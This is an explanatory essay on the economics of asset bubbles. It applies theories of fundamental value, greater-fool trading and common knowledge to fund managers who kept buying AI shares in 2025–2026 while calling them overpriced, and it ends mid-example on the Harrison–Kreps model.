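# Why investors keep buying AI assets they think are overpriced, and how long bubbles last after they are recognised

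## Bubbles, fundamental value and the greater fool

A financial bubble is a price that stays above what an asset is worth because buyers expect to resell the asset for more. The usual historical examples are the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, the shares of the South Sea Company in 1720 and the internet shares that peaked in early 2000. In 2025 and 2026 many professional investors said that shares in artificial intelligence (AI) companies were overpriced but kept buying them. Much economic theory implies that sensible people would never buy an asset they think is overpriced, while other theory explains why they might. Both start from a definition of what an asset is worth.

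### What an asset is worth

An asset's fundamental value is the total cash it will pay its owners in the future, with each payment discounted for time and risk. Discounting means a payment counts for less the later it comes, because an investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If investors want a return of 9% a year for holding a share, a $100 payment due from it in a year is worth about $92 today.

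When the payments grow at a steady rate for ever, the total reduces to next year's payment divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Take a share that will pay $5 next year, at a discount rate of 9%:

| Assumed yearly growth of payments | Fundamental value |
|---|---|
| 3% | $83 |
| 5% | $125 |
| 6% | $167 |
| 7% | $250 |

Nobody can reliably tell 5% growth from 7% growth decades ahead, yet a share is worth twice as much at 7%. Young, fast-growing companies are even harder to value. Suppose a company will pay $1 a share next year, with payments rising 25% a year until year ten and 4% a year after that. Discounted at the same 9%, the share is worth about $84, and some $65 of that comes from payments after the tenth year. If early growth is only 15%, the value drops to about $43. An investor who pays $84 and a critic who finds that price absurd may therefore agree on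 every fact about the company today and disagree only about its future growth.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that what anyone knows about the yield of a railway or a copper mine ten years ahead "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a house, whose value depends on the rents people will pay at that spot in 20, 50 or 100 years. The review still defends the concept of fundamental value, because central banks cannot observe the economy's potential output either, yet they consider it when setting interest rates. But calling an asset overpriced is always a judgement under uncertainty, and two careful people can differ by a factor of two on what it is worth.

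### What counts as a bubble

*What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) classifies 122 papers from eleven research areas and finds that the prevailing definition of a bubble is a deviation of price from the present value of expected future cash flows. Several other definitions rely on how the price behaves. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, for instance, defined a bubble as a rapid price rise that eventually collapses. But a price can rise on one piece of news and fall on another without anyone having been unreasonable, and many steep rises never reverse. In *Bubbles*, Brunnermeier (2008) defines a bubble as a price that exceeds fundamental value because current owners believe they can resell at an even higher price. This is the useful definition for studying investors who buy assets they think are overpriced.

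Brunnermeier's definition also distinguishes bubbles from ordinary error. According to Econlib, an economics website, Yahoo shares traded at $240 at the start of 2000 and at $30 a year later. The fall shows that $240 was too much, but not why people paid it. If they had all expected the profits to come and meant to keep the shares for the income, they made a bad forecast, and there was no bubble under this definition.

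Wasteful investment can occur without a bubble. Companies can build too many railways or data centres because a sincere forecast turns out to be wrong, even if no one plans to resell anything. A bubble can also form around a technology that turns out to be very useful. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, list railways, electricity and the internet among the structural changes around which bubbles have emerged. In their account, sophisticated investors gradually understood that the economic effects would take a long time and that only a few of the companies would survive.

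Bubbles and wasteful investment reinforce each other. When shares sell for more than their future payments justify, founders and builders profit by creating more of them, even if the new assets cost more than they will ever yield. Keynes also noticed that it makes sense for a promoter to spend an extravagant sum on a project if he can immediately sell it on the stock exchange at a profit.

### The greater fool

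In a greater-fool trade, an investor buys an asset they think is overpriced because they expect to sell it to a "greater fool" who will pay more. Academic papers, including Brunnermeier's, usually credit the phrase to Kindleberger, whose *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* first appeared in 1978, but the idea is older than the book.

Keynes gave the best-known account of why investors buy assets they think are overpriced. He observed that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to pay 25 for something worth 20 if you expect the market to value it at 30 in three months. Keynes thought that most professionals spent their energy on this sort of forecast, and that their actual aim was "to beat the gun" and pass the bad coin to the other fellow before he noticed.

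Keynes blamed the way organised markets work rather than the professionals' character. An owner who can sell any morning has good reason to study what other owners will think next month and little reason to study what a factory will earn in ten years. Although any one investor can sell, the community as a whole still owns the factory. Keynes used "enterprise" to mean forecasting what an asset will yield over its life and "speculation" to mean forecasting the psychology of the market, and he warned that better-organised markets raise the risk that speculation wins out.

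Keynes wrote that professionals can make this trade among themselves, without any fools among the public. He compared it to Old Maid and musical chairs, where everyone knows that the bad card is going round or that there are too few chairs. He also compared it to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A clever entrant tries to guess what the average entrant expects the average entrant to pick, rather than choosing the faces she finds prettiest or those she thinks most people do.

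The opposite view took hold among financial economists after the war, and it had a strong logical argument behind it. Brunnermeier's lecture slides contrast Keynes with Eugene Fama, who argued in 1965 that enough sophisticated traders might burst bubbles "before they really get under way".

### Why a recognised bubble should be impossible

If everyone knows that a note will pay exactly $100 on Friday and nothing else, it should not sell for $120 on Monday, ignoring interest over so short a time. Suppose the note trades each day until Thursday. A Thursday buyer can only wait for Friday's payment, so nobody will pay more than $100 that day. A Wednesday buyer can hold the note until Friday or resell it on Thursday, and gets at most $100 either way, so Wednesday's price cannot exceed $100 either. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday and then to Monday. This method of working back from the last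 date is called backward induction. It works for any asset with a known final date, however distant, provided that all the traders reason this way and trust one another to do so.

Removing the final trading date is not enough to make a bubble possible. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) shows this with a share that pays $1 a year forever and two traders who value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, a steep discount that keeps the arithmetic simple. The share is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or $1. Suppose the two traders sell it back and forth at yearly prices of $2, $3, $5 and $9. Each purchase looks fair, because a buyer who pays $2 collects a $1 dividend and sells for $3 a year later, and that $4 is worth $2 today. The excess over fundamental value rises from $1 to $2, $4 and $8, growing at exactly the rate of return the traders demand.

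But their plans cannot both succeed. The original owner plans to sell at the start and leave with $2, while the other trader plans to buy, collect the dividend, resell and leave without a loss. Together they count on $2 from a share whose payments are worth $1. Tirole concludes that with a finite number of traders, not everyone can avoid "getting stuck with a hot potato", and fully rational traders who see this will not start.

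A bubble can still survive if new buyers never stop arriving, as when each generation sells to the next, and if the economy grows at least as fast as the interest rate. Such a bubble must be able to last for ever. *Why Bubbles Occur* describes a test of that idea by Giglio and colleagues, who compared homes in Britain and Singapore sold on leases of hundreds of years with homes owned outright. Only the homes owned outright could carry an everlasting bubble, because the leases eventually end. Both kinds sold at the same price, even in the housing booms of the mid-2000s, so everlasting bubbles are a poor explanation of those booms.

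A second family of results, the no-trade theorems, concerns people with different information. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved that, under certain conditions, new private information gives traders no reason to trade, because each would take the other's willingness to trade as bad news. The traders must dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and start from a position that no further exchange could improve for all of them. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable.

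Their worked example is an even-money bet on a question with two possible answers, A and B. Each bettor has a partial clue about a number from 1 to 5, which bears on the answer. Ada knows that the number is 3 or 4, which makes A two-thirds likely. Bo knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes B two-thirds likely. So Ada backs A, Bo backs B, and both seem to have a good bet. But Ada can learn something from Bo's willingness to bet. If his clue had been "4 or 5", he would have worked out that she would accept only if the number were 4, which favours A, and he would have refused. His acceptance therefore rules out 4, so the number must be 3, where the odds are exactly even. Bo can reason the same way. If either of them is even slightly averse to risk, that person will refuse the bet.

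Tirole reached a similar result for markets and stated the assumptions it depends on. Speculation becomes possible again if some traders enjoy risk, are irrational, must trade whatever the price, or use the market to insure themselves, or if traders start from different beliefs and not just different information, and real stock markets include all of these people.

Backward induction also describes actual behaviour badly. Brunnermeier points to experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A player does better to stop if the opponent would stop on the next move, and to continue if the opponent would continue. Since the game has a known last move, the reasoning used for the $100 note implies that the first player should stop at once. In the laboratory, players continue for a while.

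### When everyone knows, but not that everyone knows

These arguments assume that every trader knows the price is too high, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The weaker condition, in which everyone knows a fact but may be unsure whether the others know it, is called mutual knowledge.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla hold shares in a company that is waiting for a big contract. The shares are worth $100 each if the contract goes ahead and $10 if it does not. They trade at $50 today. If no bad news comes out, they will trade at $80 tomorrow because the contract will look safer. This morning, all three received private letters saying that the contract is dead, but not who else had been told.

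All three therefore know that the shares are worth $10. But Ann thinks that Ben or Carla may not have received a letter and may buy her shares tomorrow. If she sees a 60% chance of selling to one of them for $80, waiting is worth 0.6 × $80 + 0.4 × $10, or $52, which is more than the $50 she would get by selling now. Ben and Carla make the same calculation, so nobody sells today and the shares stay overpriced even though all three know it. Tomorrow they all try to sell and find no buyer.

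Now suppose somebody reads the letter aloud with all three of them in the room. Nobody learns anything new about the contract, but each learns that the other two know what is in the letter, and that they know she knows. None of them can hope to find a buyer any more, so the price immediately falls to $10.

*Finite Bubbles with Short Sale Constraints and Asymmetric Information* (Allen, Morris and Postlewaite, 1993) presented the first formal model of this kind. It defines a strong bubble as a price that is certain to exceed what the asset will pay. In the model, rational people hold such an asset even though trading must end by a fixed date. This requires both private information and a limit on short selling (borrowing a share in order to sell it). Without that limit, an investor with such information would sell heavily today and reveal it to others.

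Someone must also have a reason to buy. *Should Central Banks Burst Bubbles?* (Conlon, 2005) describes buyers who cannot tell "bad sellers", who know that the asset is worthless, from "good sellers", who think it may be valuable but sell for ordinary reasons such as hedging. They buy because the gain from dealing with a good seller makes up for the risk of meeting a bad one. In a strong bubble, everyone is a bad seller, and each hopes to meet a buyer.

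One objection is that this describes secret doubts, while doubts about famous bubbles have usually been public. Steve Ballmer, then president of Microsoft, said in 1999 that "there is such an overvaluation of technology stocks that it is absurd", and he included Microsoft's own. Conlon (2004), in *Simple Finite Horizon Bubbles Robust to Higher Order Knowledge*, quotes the remark and addresses the objection. In his model two players each receive a private number, which limits how long good news can last. The asset pays off only if the numbers are high, and each player knows the other's number only to within one. If both hold a 2, both know that the asset is worthless. But each thinks that the other may hold a 3, and that a player with a 3 may suspect the other holds a 4, and so on upwards. The price doubles every period or drops to zero, with even odds, so a player loses nothing on average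 by staying in. The bubble can survive any finite number of layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows", as long as there are at least two more trading periods than layers.

Conlon concedes that if the probabilities in his model change slightly, players can begin to infer each other's private information from prices, which ends the bubble. Later models fix this by adding noise, such as sellers who need cash at any price. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, investors instead notice the overpricing one after another, and none knows how early he noticed compared with the others. Levin (2006) works out in *Bubbles and Crashes* that if it takes a year for every investor to notice, it takes a second year before everyone knows that everyone has noticed. Each further level of knowledge takes another year, so the overpricing never becomes common knowledge on its own.

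A public announcement can immediately make it common knowledge that an asset is overpriced, even if the announcement contains no new facts about the asset. In Conlon's 2005 model, a central bank calls an asset overpriced only when every private investor already knows that it is. The announcement still ends the bubble, because each seller who knows the asset is worthless learns that the other sellers know it too. As a side effect, when the bank stays silent, investors holding an asset they know is worthless become more confident of finding a buyer.

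## Doubt about AI prices, and the case that the prices are right

Each month Bank of America asks 160 to 200 fund managers, who together run around half a trillion dollars, what they own and what worries them. Since the autumn of 2025 many of them have said that AI shares are in a bubble, yet as a group they have kept very little cash and continued to hold technology shares. They may be riding a bubble, or the prices may be defensible and the managers may use the word "bubble" more loosely than economists do.

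### How fund managers answered, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, 41% of the managers said AI shares were in a bubble and 48% said they were not. A month later the split was 54% to 38%, with more doubters than ever before, according to Baxter (2025), *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism*. The managers nevertheless had their largest holdings of shares in eight months and only 3.8% of their money in cash. A manager who expects prices to fall soon has good reason to sell and hold the cash, so cash levels are a useful check on what managers say. They had also been adding to technology, and Lloyds Bank's *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears* (2025) reports that the sector's net overweight rose ten points in September. Net overweight is the share of managers who hold more of a sector than their benchmark index does, minus the share who hold less.

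In November 2025, 53% of fund managers saw a bubble. *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that, for the first time in two decades, more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. Yet their cash holdings fell to 3.7%, and 53% of them believed that AI was already raising productivity. In December cash fell to 3.3%, the lowest level the bank had ever recorded, according to Rimmer in *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high*.

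Doubt then faded while prices climbed, but later rose again. The bank also asks managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. In June 2026, 28% chose an AI bubble, according to *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter, 2026). *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers* (Dew, 2026) reports a rise of more than 400% in two months, so fewer than 6% can have chosen it in April. Meanwhile, a large exchange-traded fund of semiconductor shares had gained 99% since January, according to *Why Semiconductors Are A Crowded Trade Among Investors* (Miller, 2026).

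In July, a record 82% of the managers named owning semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade. Some had trimmed their technology holdings, but none reported selling the sector short (Masoni, 2026). *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that only 43% now said AI shares were in a bubble, while 48% said they were not. In August the managers' cash holdings fell to 3.5%, the sixth-lowest reading since the survey began in 1998, and *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* (Jones, 2026) reported the highest allocation to global shares since November 2021.

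By October 2026 a net 37% of fund managers were overweight in technology, the most since August 2020. In the same poll, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (JRJ, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027* (García Villarejo, 2026) said that managers that month feared a bubble while redoubling their bet.

The bet shrank quickly after that. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reported a net overweight in technology of just 12% in November, after technology shares had tumbled on worries about data-centre spending. About half of the managers expected at least one hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, to announce a spending cut within six months. The managers moved away from technology but stayed in the stock market.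 Their cash holdings fell from 3.9% to 3.6%, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Bank of America* (2026), put their net overweight in shares overall at 41%, only three points lower than in October.

### What the survey can and cannot show

Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) explains that the figure that fell from 37% to 12% is the percentage of managers who are overweight technology shares minus the percentage who are underweight. It doesn't measure how much each manager owns, so the fall doesn't mean that managers sold two-thirds of their technology shares. With 169 respondents, the 25-point drop needs only about 42 managers to go from overweight to neutral, or about 21 to go from overweight to underweight, and each might have sold a little or a lot.

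Small differences between answers also mean little. In October, 45% of respondents expected a bubble and 42% were on the other side. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all fund managers, which they are not, the 45% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, well over the gap between the two groups. Wording matters too, because the same person can give different answers to "Are AI shares in a bubble?", "Will there be an AI bubble in 2027?" and "What is the biggest tail risk?" The share who pick an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk also depends on what other risks worry them. It fell from 45% to 32% between July and August 2026, as more managers picked a disorderly rise in bond yields.

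The biggest gap in the evidence on why people hold assets they think are overpriced is that the published totals do not link each manager's opinion to that manager's holdings. In October 2026, for example, a net 37% overweight could mean that 45% of managers were overweight and 8% were underweight. That 45% could all have come from the 55% who did not expect a bubble, in which case nobody was making a greater-fool trade, or it could have included every manager who did expect one. Telling these cases apart would require a table of managers' opinions against their positions.

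The totals do support a weaker conclusion, that most of the 43% of respondents who saw a bubble in July 2026 very probably owned AI shares, even if they owned fewer than their colleagues did. No respondent was short the technology sector that month, and a manager who is neutral on technology still owns it in proportion to its weight in the benchmark. By late 2025 the five largest American companies, all heavily involved in AI, made up about 30% of the S&P 500. It is unknown whether the managers who saw a bubble were also buying more.

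Other evidence on positions is also mixed. According to JRJ, Goldman Sachs data showed hedge funds selling more technology shares than they bought in early October. Yet the seven largest technology companies, the "Magnificent Seven", made up 22% of the funds' exposure to American shares, up from 14% in June and the highest on record. In the week to 11 November, when the survey's respondents were cutting back, investors put a net $2.62 billion into technology funds worldwide, Eastmoney reported. Savers who buy such funds do not take part in the survey.

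The answers have not been much use for timing either. Bank of America treats cash of 4% or less as a signal to sell shares. Lichtenberg reported the bank's finding that stocks fell in the one to three months after each of 20 such readings since 2002, but investingLive (2026) put the median decline at only 1% after 24 sell signals in 15 years. *The bulls are too bullish* (Edwards, 2025) described a related indicator that also gave a sell signal in December 2025, and semiconductor shares nearly doubled over the next six months.

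The survey adds something to the theory of common knowledge. In Conlon's model, a public statement that an asset is overpriced ends the bubble. Bank of America has in effect made such a statement several times, but prices kept rising. One plausible reason is that the bank's results showed disagreement among managers. In October 2025, 54% of those surveyed saw a bubble and 38% did not, so a manager who planned to sell later could infer from the 38% that there were still people to sell to.

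### Public warnings and what prices did next

Warnings about AI prices began long before the survey's doubters became a majority. In May 2023, when the S&P 500 stood near 4,200, Michael Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist who leads the survey, called AI a "baby bubble". In June 2024 Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, questioned whether AI would ever solve problems valuable enough to repay about $1 trillion of planned spending. By early October 2025 the index had passed 6,700, despite losing almost a fifth of its value early that year during a scare over tariffs. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, cost about six times as much as when Hartnett spoke.

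Some of the warnings about AI prices came from people who were spending money on AI. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose "a phenomenal amount of money". He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Less than two months later, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring. The buyers were professional investors who could easily have heard Altman's remark.

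Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said at a conference in Turin in October 2025 that AI was in an "industrial bubble", in which investors fund good and bad ideas alike. He thought society would still gain, because the inventions outlast the companies that go under. His prediction of wasteful investment around a useful technology does not establish whether Amazon shares were overpriced that day.

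On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It judged valuations to be stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The same day Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Both were worried mainly about the damage a fall would do to lending and growth, and neither said when one might come.

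Prices kept rising for most of the next year. JRJ reported in October 2026 that the S&P 500 had gained nearly 120% in its four-year rise, which puts it around 7,800, about 15% above its level on the day of the Bank of England's warning. Semiconductor shares rose far more, but by 16 November the main index of American-listed chip companies was 27% below its level in early October. An investor whose holding doubles and then loses 27% is still 46% ahead. So far, the warnings have therefore been poor advice on timing, at least for anyone who sold chip shares in response. They may still be right about value, since a price can rise for years and still be too high.

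### Earnings and revenue

People who defend AI prices start with profits. A share price is profit per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. When people buy mainly to resell, one would expect the ratio to rise while profits lag.

Nvidia's profits grew faster than its share price from 2023 to 2025. The company earned $4.4 billion on sales of $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and $72.9 billion on sales of $130.5 billion two years later. The share price rose about sixfold between the two year-ends while profit per share rose about seventeenfold, so the price-earnings ratio fell from about 112 to about 41. The starting year was a bad one for Nvidia, which exaggerates the growth in profits. But the ratio also fell when measured from the better year before it, as profits rose more than sevenfold and the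 price about fivefold. Sales reached about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Investors who bought in early 2023, at a price that looked absurd, had underestimated how much the company would grow.

The AI developers have grown faster still, from a smaller base. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, went from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, or 27 times revenue. Very few companies have ever justified such a price. But if Anthropic's revenue grew another fivefold, less than it had grown since the start of 2025, and the company kept 25 cents of each dollar as profit, $380 billion would be about 22 times profits, an ordinary price for a large American company.

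The managers in the survey seem to have reasoned this way. In August 2026, a net 37% expected profits to grow by 10% or more over the next twelve months, the most since August 2021. An investor who expects this can own a lot of shares without counting on someone else to overpay for them later.

A weak point in this argument is that Nvidia's profits come mostly from hyperscalers and AI developers, who buy chips in the hope of future revenue. Its sales show that these customers believe in AI and can still fund their purchases, but not that end users will pay enough to cover the cost. Revenue such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's is better evidence of what users will pay, although a company can also increase its sales by charging less than its service costs to run.

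### Why uncertainty can raise a price

The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi defended high share prices by arguing that a company's shares are worth more when investors know less about its future growth. They made the general argument in 2003 and applied it to the Nasdaq in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006).

The share in the earlier example will pay $5 next year. An investor might think its payments are equally likely to grow by 3% a year, which would make it worth $83, or by 7%, which would make it worth $250. The share is then worth $167 to her, the average of the two values. That is a third more than it is worth to someone who is certain of 5% growth, although her average forecast is also 5%. Because growth compounds, faster growth than expected adds more to the share's value than a shortfall of the same size takes away.

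A more general version takes one line of mathematics. Let a company's profits after ten years be proportional to e^(10g), where g is its average yearly growth rate over the decade. Suppose that investors' beliefs about g follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so that they see about two chances in three that growth will be within σ of their central forecast. Expected profits are then higher than if they were sure of the central forecast, by a factor of

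e^(½ × σ² × 10²).

With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, σ is 0.10, the exponent is ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, and the factor is about 1.65. Uncertainty alone adds 65% to the value. The 10 points are a round number for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Standard deviation of average growth | Value compared with certain growth |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.13 times |
| 10 points | 1.65 times |
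| 15 points | 3.08 times |
| 20 points | 7.39 times |

As the years pass, investors find out how fast the company really grows, and the extra value disappears. If growth exactly matches the central forecast, the price drops from 1.65 to 1, a fall of 39%, even though the forecast was right. The original price was fair on average, but there is a 69% chance that the company ends up worth less than investors paid for it, and a 16% chance that it ends up worth at least 65% more than they paid. In about seven cases out of ten, observers looking back would see a bubble, even though no investor had made a mistake or planned to resell to someone who would overpay.

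A manager who says in the survey that AI shares are in a bubble may mean that they cost more than they are worth, or only that they will probably fall. Under Pastor and Veronesi's account, someone can believe that the shares will probably fall and still own them at a fair price, for the smaller chance of a very large gain.

Pastor and Veronesi tested the idea on the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock market. They calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profitability to justify prices at the March 2000 peak, and found that level of uncertainty high but plausible. They also pointed out that great uncertainty should make prices volatile, because each piece of news changes beliefs a lot, and Nasdaq shares were unusually volatile.

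That test is hard to rely on because value is very sensitive to σ, which nobody can observe directly. Assuming slightly more uncertainty will justify almost any price. In the table, raising σ from 10 points to 15 nearly doubles the value. Finding that some plausible level of uncertainty fits the prices is much weaker evidence than predicting the prices from uncertainty measured independently.

Another reason to think the argument is weaker for AI shares in 2026 than for small internet companies in 1999 is that investors dislike risk they cannot spread. They need little reward for uncertainty about one small company, because they can spread it across a large portfolio, but they cannot do this with uncertainty about AI as a whole when a handful of companies make up 30% of the index. If they demand an extra five percentage points of return a year for bearing that risk, ten years of discounting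 multiplies the value by e^(−0.5), which cancels the whole gain from a σ of 10 points. Pastor and Veronesi's later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), centres on this kind of risk. In their model, a new technology starts out small, with risks that investors can spread, and its shares rise. If the whole economy then looks likely to adopt it, everybody shares the risk, investors demand a higher return, and prices fall even though the technology has succeeded.

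The other reason is that large companies have less room to grow. In the 10-point example, half of the total value comes from the best sixth of the outcomes, in which growth beats the central forecast by more than 10 points a year for a decade. A company with $50 million in sales can do that. Nvidia earned roughly $120 billion in the year to January 2026. If the central forecast were 10% and growth came in at 30%, its profits after ten years would be about twenty times larger, or $2.4 trillion, more than half of what all American companies together earn today. Outcomes like that are close to impossible. If they are removed, so that growth can beat the forecast by 10 points at most, the gain from uncertainty shrinks from 65% to about 26%. The theory can therefore explain much of the price of a young AI developer, but less of the price of a giant.

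### Valuations in 2000 and now

People on both sides compare AI prices with those of the internet boom, and they get different answers because they use different ratios.

| Measure for American shares | Around the 2000 peak | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 price relative to expected profits for the next year | about 25 | about 22 |
| S&P 500 price relative to average profits of the past ten years, adjusted for inflation | about 44 | about 40 |
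| Interest rate on ten-year US government bonds | about 6% | about 4% |

The second row is the ratio that the economist Robert Shiller made popular, and the Bank of England used it to compare 2025 with the dot-com peak. Its ten-year average of profits includes years from before the AI boom, so the ratio looks high for any market whose profits have recently jumped. The ratio of prices to expected profits avoids this problem, but it depends on analysts' forecasts, and the disagreement over AI prices is about whether those forecasts are right. The Bank of England acknowledged that the market looked less extreme on forward-looking measures like this one.

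The leading companies in 2025 were clearly cheaper relative to expected profits than the largest companies of the late 1990s. *Why We Are Not in a Bubble... Yet*, an October 2025 report by Goldman Sachs strategists led by Peter Oppenheimer, put the Magnificent Seven at typically about 27 times expected profits, around half the earlier ratio. This is strong evidence that the valuations of the largest companies in 2025 were not a repeat of 2000. It is little help in judging smaller AI companies without profits, which have no price-earnings ratio to compare.

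Interest rates also helped justify the 2025 prices, but less so a year later. At 25 times profits, a buyer in 2000 got $4 of yearly profit for every $100 invested, when a government bond paid about $6. At 22 times, a buyer in autumn 2025 got about $4.50, when a bond paid about $4. By October 2026 the ten-year bond paid 5.19%, according to JRJ. If shares still cost 22 times expected profits, buyers were once again accepting less than the bond paid and relying on growth to make up the difference. This comparison is crude, since profits can grow and bond interest cannot. But higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits most, and most of the profits people expect from AI are distant.

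### Evidence that would separate the two views

A fall in prices will not show whether AI assets were overpriced. Prices fall when a bubble ends, but under Pastor and Veronesi's account a fall is also the most likely result when investors learn the truth about a promising technology. The sell-off in the autumn of 2026 fits both explanations. Managers told Bank of America that they expected hyperscalers to spend less. This is news about future profits, but a manager who was waiting for others to sell would also take it as a signal to sell before them.

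Revenue is more informative. If AI prices rest on reasonable forecasts, spending by final users should grow fast enough to cover the cost of the data centres, and prices should respond mainly to news about that spending. If prices rest on buyers' hopes of reselling at a higher price, they should also move without such news, such as when new buyers arrive or early investors become free to sell. If uncertainty explains the high prices, the highest valuations should be at young companies whose prospects are hardest to judge, and the prices of options, which pay off when shares move a lot, should show that traders expect an unusually wide range of outcomes.

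The most direct evidence would come from the managers. Bank of America could report the technology holdings of managers who see a bubble separately from those of managers who do not. It could also ask, following Keynes, what each manager would pay for her AI shares if she could not sell them for ten years. A manager who would pay about the market price believes in the profits, whatever she expects over the next six months, while one who would pay only half is counting on selling the shares to someone else.

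## Buying in order to resell

A manager might pay $60 for an AI share that she had to keep for ten years, but $100 if she could sell it whenever she liked. The right to resell would then be worth $40 to her. Economists have two explanations for why paying that extra $40 could be sensible. In one, the $40 is the stake in a fair gamble that pays off for as long as the bubble lasts. In the other, investors disagree about what the share is worth, so she may later find a buyer who values it more than she does.

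### A bubble as a fair gamble

In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson worked out how a bubble could survive among investors who all know that it exists and that it will burst. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* (1995), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes their model. The price consists of fundamental value plus a bubble. The fundamental part earns its return from the cash the asset pays and from growth in that cash. The bubble pays no cash, so its owner has to earn the whole return from its growth. If investors want a yearly return of r, then

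bubble today = expected bubble next year ÷ (1 + r).

Now add a chance q that the bubble bursts in any given year, provided it has lasted so far. Economists call this chance the hazard rate. Because a burst wipes out the bubble, growth in the years when it survives has to make up for the loss. In each of those years the bubble must be multiplied by

(1 + r) ÷ (1 − q).

If investors require a return of 5% and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year (the hazard rate), the bubble must grow by 31% in every year it survives, because 1.05 ÷ 0.80 = 1.3125. An investor who pays $20 more than an asset is worth has an 80% chance that this excess will be $26.25 a year later and a 20% chance that it will be zero. The average is $21, which gives her the 5% return she requires.

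Take a share with a fundamental value of $80, growing at 5% a year because the company pays no dividends yet, and a bubble of $20:

| Years the bubble has lasted | Fundamental value | Bubble | Price | Chance of lasting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $20 | $100 | 100% |
| 1 | $84 | $26 | $110 | 80% |
| 3 | $93 | $45 | $138 | 51% |
| 5 | $102 | $78 | $180 | 33% |

A buyer in the fifth year knowingly pays $180 for something worth $102 and still earns 5% a year on average. But the possible loss is larger than it was at the start, because a burst would now take 43% of the price instead of 20%.

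The gamble is only fair, so it gives nobody a strong reason to buy. An investor who dislikes risk would want an expected return above 5%, and the bubble would then have to grow faster. It must also grow faster if investors become more afraid of a burst. If they come to think that the yearly chance of one is 40% rather than 20%, the bubble must grow by 75% in each year it survives. Blanchard and Watson allowed this chance to change, for instance with the age of the bubble or the distance between price and fundamental value. The price can therefore accelerate while the people who hold the asset grow more worried.

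The argument breaks down if the asset has a known last trading day, because backward induction then rules the bubble out.

It also breaks down if the supply of buyers or money is limited. At 31% a year, a $10 billion bubble that lasted thirty years would reach about $35 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The chance that it lasts that long is only about one in 800, but investors who thought ahead would see that at some price nobody could afford to buy. They would then refuse to buy just below that price, because they could not resell, and so on back to today's price. Tirole's proof that a finite group of traders cannot all resell an overpriced asset shows that a limited number of buyers has the same effect.

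Such a bubble also cannot easily begin. If the bubble is zero today, it has to be zero on average next year. It cannot be negative, because a negative bubble would also have to keep growing and would eventually push the price below zero. So it must be exactly zero next year and every year after that. A rational bubble therefore has to exist from the first day of trading, and investors' excitement about a new technology cannot start one later.

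Taken literally, then, the model is a poor account of a boom in ordinary shares. But it can still be used to calculate the return an investor needs to hold an asset she knows is overpriced, if she expects new buyers to keep coming for as long as she plans to stay invested and does not consider what happens after that.

### Selling to someone who disagrees

Tirole's proof also requires traders to start from the same beliefs. In 1978 the economists J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps had already shown that when traders' beliefs differ, a buyer may pay more than she thinks an asset is worth because she may later be able to sell it to someone more optimistic.

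Brunnermeier gives an example with two investors, here named Dana and Eli, and a share that makes a single payment in two years. News about the company next year is equally likely to be good or bad. After good news the payment will be either $100 or $50, and after bad news either $50 or nothing. Interest does not matter in the example, and neither investor minds risk.

Dana thinks that the news is a strong guide to what follows. After good news she would put the chance of the higher payment at 80%, and after bad news at 20%. Eli thinks that the news says nothing about what comes next, and he would put the chance of the higher payment at 50% in both cases. Their valuations next year will be:

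| News | Dana's valuation | Eli's valuation | Price next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $90 | $75 | $90 |
| Bad | $10 | $25 | $25 |

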